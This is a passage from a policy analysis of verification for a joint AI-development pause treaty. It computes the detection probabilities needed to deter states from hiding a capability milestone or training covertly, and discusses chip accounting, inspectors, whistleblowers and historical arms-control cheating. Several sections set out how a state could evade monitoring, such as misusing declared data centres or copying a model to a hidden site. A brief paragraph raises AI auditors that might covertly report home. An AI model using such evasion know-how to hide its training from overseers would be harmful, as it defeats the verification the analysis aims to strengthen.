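These thresholds account only for a state's position relative to others, so they underestimate how willing a government that fears the technology would be to declare. Under a joint clause, A would declare without any monitoring if it considered the danger from its secret work as bad as falling more than 14 months behind. Under an individual trigger, it would have to consider the danger as bad as falling more than 36 months behind.

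B is less useful as an alarm when A has a longer lead. If A is 24 months ahead, B won't cross the milestone within the year, so A can hide for all twelve months and end 48 months ahead instead of 24. If discovery still left A 14 months behind, as in the seven-month example, the threshold would be 24/62, or 39%, but the other parties would have to set A back 38 months compared with honesty. In the seven-month example, discovery sets A back only 21 months. If it did the same here, A would end three months ahead even after discovery, and the threshold would be 24/45, or 53%.

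### Going on in secret after activation

Once the clause has activated, A ends the year 7 months ahead if it is honest and 43 months ahead if it secretly continues. Deterring A from secretly continuing requires a detection chance of (43 − 7)/(43 + 14) = 36/57, or about 63%.

B ends the year seven months behind if it is honest, 15 months ahead if it secretly continues and isn't caught, and 14 months behind if it is caught. Deterring it takes a chance of detection of about 76% ((15 + 7)/(15 + 14) = 22/29).

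B is harder to deter because it has less to lose. It is already seven months behind if it complies, so a penalty that leaves it 14 months behind sets it back only seven more. Under an individual trigger, B would draw level with A if it complied, and a 52% chance of detection (15/29) would be enough to stop it from continuing secretly after its own crossing. A would need 72%, as before. The joint clause therefore makes the leader somewhat easier to deter after activation and the follower much harder.

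If A is dishonest, its best strategy is to declare its crossing immediately and then continue in secret. The declaration stops B on the first day, so A ends 43 months ahead, compared with 36 if it hides throughout. A prompt, honest-looking declaration therefore doesn't show that a state intends to comply. The 40% figure matters only if monitoring after activation is already good enough to stop A from using this strategy.

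A heavier penalty lowers all four thresholds.

| Act | Caught cheat ends 7 behind | 14 behind | 28 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hides its crossing, individual trigger | 84% | 72% | 56% |
| A hides its crossing, joint clause | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| A continues covertly, joint clause | 72% | 63% | 51% |
| B continues covertly, joint clause | 100% | 76% | 51% |

If the penalty only puts a cheating state seven months behind, B loses nothing by being caught, because it would be seven months behind anyway. Only certain detection would then deter B.

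Even the 14-month penalty would be hard to impose on A. Suppose B discovers A's hidden crossing after three months, with A at 9 and B at −4. If A then stops and B works for the rest of the year, B reaches 15 and A is only six months behind. To end up about 15 months behind, A would also have to delete everything it had built in secret. Such a penalty requires B to cross the milestone and advance at triple pace, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. Sanctions or the loss of imported chips would punish A without creating that danger, but their effect on A's position is much harder to predict.

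### When the country that reports pays for it

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, already require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak of possible international concern. Other governments then often restrict travel from the reporting country.

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus on 24 November 2021. The next day Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries. The WHO, which named the variant Omicron on 26 November, had advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, which showed that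 the variant had already spread elsewhere when the bans were imposed on the country that had searched hardest for it.

This creates nearly the same incentives as an individual trigger, because the reporting state bears the burden and its neighbours bear it only if they are unlucky. A joint clause would make every party accept the same restrictions, so the reporting state would at least not fall behind the others. This is the reasoning behind the fall from 72% to 40%.

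South Africa did report the variant even though it could expect to suffer for it, but this one case is weak evidence that A would report a crossing. South Africa's scientists worked openly and shared their sequences, and other countries would have found the variant within days or weeks anyway, so hiding it would have gained very little. A could gain many months of progress by hiding an AI crossing, and the people who know about it work in closed facilities.

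A more useful precedent is the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which governments adopted after China withheld information about SARS in early 2003. Under the revision, the WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to report. It can consider unofficial information and ask the state concerned to verify it, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. Drafters could give the joint body a similar power to act on a leak, a research paper or a tip from an employee.

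### When one side kept going

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention is much less encouraging. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The convention, which entered into force in 1975, banned all its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme. From about 1974 it used Biopreparat, a network of institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and officially did civilian work on vaccines and other products.

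In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government raised its suspicions the following year, but it could neither prove them nor do much about them. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments got a much clearer account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992.

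The Soviet programme grew for about fifteen years before a senior insider exposed it. In the AI model, a cheating state needs to hide for only twelve months. The Soviet programme also had a laboratory accident that killed dozens of people, which covert AI training would probably not cause.

Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were secretly continuing too. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not convincingly show this. A and B could easily make the same mistake about each other, and in an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is cheating is enough to make a state cheat.

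The convention's failure doesn't show that inspections would have worked. Biological research is cheap, needs little space and looks much like medicine. Leading AI laboratories, by contrast, need enormous quantities of specialised chips, which is the main argument for verification.

### Counting the chips

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, the Plan A team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments should be able to find the largest existing sites by their electricity use, which is as much as a power station produces, and most of the remaining chips through chip companies' sales records. The team expects these methods to trace 98.5%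 of existing chips, and calculates that a state would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%.

In the discussion below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if its government had competently planned the diversion of chips in advance. The project would have around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being discovered. The team thinks the deal itself is about five times as likely to dissolve or badly degrade by then.

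If these figures are right, counting chips makes cheating less rewarding as well as easier to catch. Davidson used a rule of thumb that ten times the computing power gives five times the speed. By that rule, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power would be roughly 11 times slower. If A continued in secret at that speed for a year, it would gain about three months of work instead of 36. The chance of detection needed to deter A would fall from 63% to about 14%, and the chance needed to deter B would fall from 76% to about 14%. The rule is only a rough guess and may not apply to such a small project, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

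However, a joint activation clause starts from a worse position than Plan A. Plan A's covert project begins with AI well short of the top experts. When a joint clause activates, state A already has an AI that can do much of AI research, and could have copied it to a hidden site the day before. A covert project that starts with that AI might need far less than a decade.

Better algorithms would also help a hidden project. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a project with one-thirtieth as much could match the leading laboratories' results about three years later. Commenters on *AI 2040* worry that somebody might suddenly discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One points out that if Chinese and American researchers were working in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and could then defect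 in secret. Another replies that such a discovery is unlikely in a small laboratory, because roughly 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. Nobody has good evidence on how likely it is, but the risk is clearly smaller in a one-year pause than in a fourteen-year one.

Friedman objects that much of the monitoring system doesn't exist. The project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, yet in the scenario, governments account for nearly all the world's AI computing power within about three years. He also argues that the system would still depend on trust, because A and B would have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for weighing evidence and each other's first declaration of what they own.

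Anthropic is more pessimistic about detection. It says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", because their inputs have many other uses, and considers the incentive to defect quietly enormous. This is compatible with the 99% estimate because the two concern different things. Governments can find a large data centre without much trouble, but from outside they can't easily tell whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A cheat might therefore do better to misuse a declared data centre than to build a secret one.

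Satellites help mainly with finding data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a Khazna site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and finds that company announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground. Analysts can use such images to check a state's declaration, but they need people or monitoring equipment inside the data center to see how the state is using its chips.

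### People who might find out

Resident auditors would be the most direct source of information, but auditors currently get far less access than A and B would need. A METR staff member describes in Planned Obsolescence how the evaluator prepared its 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to send each company specific questions that were obviously connected to that risk, and couldn't ask open ones such as how the company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them.

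METR also placed one tester inside a company for three weeks. He was not allowed to tell even his own manager what he saw. This is much better than a questionnaire, but these companies had volunteered. A government intent on cheating would choose what the tester saw much more carefully.

Whistleblowers could cover some of what auditors miss. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for employees might be enough to check how American companies use their computing power, if the penalties were harsh. Scher and colleagues would combine whistleblowers with intelligence work, chip sales records, monitoring of electricity use and *challenge inspections*, which one party can demand at short notice at a site it suspects.

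The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the secret project. If a hundred people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it within a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, which is just enough to deter A from continuing after activation. With twenty people, the chance falls to 18%. An AI that has crossed the milestone can do most of the research itself, so a covert project may need very few people. And 1% is probably far too high for a closed state, given that Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and kept its senior scientists from defecting for about fifteen years.

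Spies also have few potential informants, though they can intercept communications or break into computers. Detection may depend heavily on luck, as it did in Iraq. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and for years afterwards concealed parts of it and most of its biological weapons programme. Outsiders discovered these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute.

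Somebody also has to act on the evidence. Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, argues that Plan A is weakest where somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the computing records is a bookkeeping error or a covert project. In the failures that the Plan A team imagines, the monitoring works, but officials under pressure explain the alarm away. The thresholds above apply only if detection always leads to punishment. If inspectors had a 70% chance of noticing A's hidden crossing, and the joint body acted on half of what they noticed, the chance of punishment would be 35%, too low to make A declare. The American government noticed a great deal after Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet programme continued for another decade.

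### When inspections are a threat

More inspection could expose hidden progress, but states have often refused it even when they had nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two states, one that could arm and one that watches it. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the watching state could use what it learns to attack or win an arms race. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

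In their model, a secret effort to arm succeeds in each period with probability λ, and the rival then learns of it immediately. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is therefore

λ + τ(1 − λ)

With λ at 20% and τ at 30%, the chance of discovery is 44%. This assumes that success reveals itself, which suits a new weapon because a state has to show it to frighten anyone. But A could keep a better AI researcher secret and still use it. Without automatic discovery, the chance falls to 24%, and inspectors would have to make up the difference.

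Coe and Vaynman find that, without the conflict between transparency and security, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They blame this conflict for failures in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but could never convince anyone of this, and its refusals contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

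Coe and Vaynman think interwar governments managed to limit large warships because spies could check the ships well enough. Their explanation fits the 1920s better than the late 1930s, when Japan hid the size of the *Yamato* by closing its shipyards to outsiders.

AI has several features that make the conflict worse. Inspectors have to look more closely when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and they learn more when other secrets are kept in the same place. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A data centre might hold a company's best algorithms, its customers' records and a model that the armed forces use. If B's inspectors learned enough in A's laboratories to save B three months of research, the lead A keeps by complying would fall from seven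 months to four. A's inspectors in B would learn where B's chips are and how to disable them.

The severity of the problem differs between the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening in a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, where outsiders already know a good deal. The United States fits that description better than China does, but it also has more valuable research to lose.

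The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors. A copy of an AI system could examine everything in a laboratory, report only whether the state was complying, and then have its memory wiped, which is impossible with a human inspector. If this worked, it could greatly reduce the conflict between transparency and security. But the inspected state would have to be sure that the auditor wasn't sending anything else home, and the other state would have to be sure that the inspected state hadn't tampered with it. Both would also be relying on a technology that the treaty treats as dangerous.

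In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes accept intrusive verification when a change of leadership or social unrest makes the other side's behaviour less certain. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. If Vaynman is right, A and B might accept inspectors they would have refused a year earlier, so drafters would need to have the inspection rules ready.

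Plan A avoids much of the difficulty by requiring laboratories to publish nearly all their research, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal. The METR employee writing in Planned Obsolescence thinks that checking compliance would then be almost trivial, since researchers at rival companies could see what a laboratory was doing. She also recognises that the losses would include companies' enormously valuable trade secrets and a large part of the American lead.
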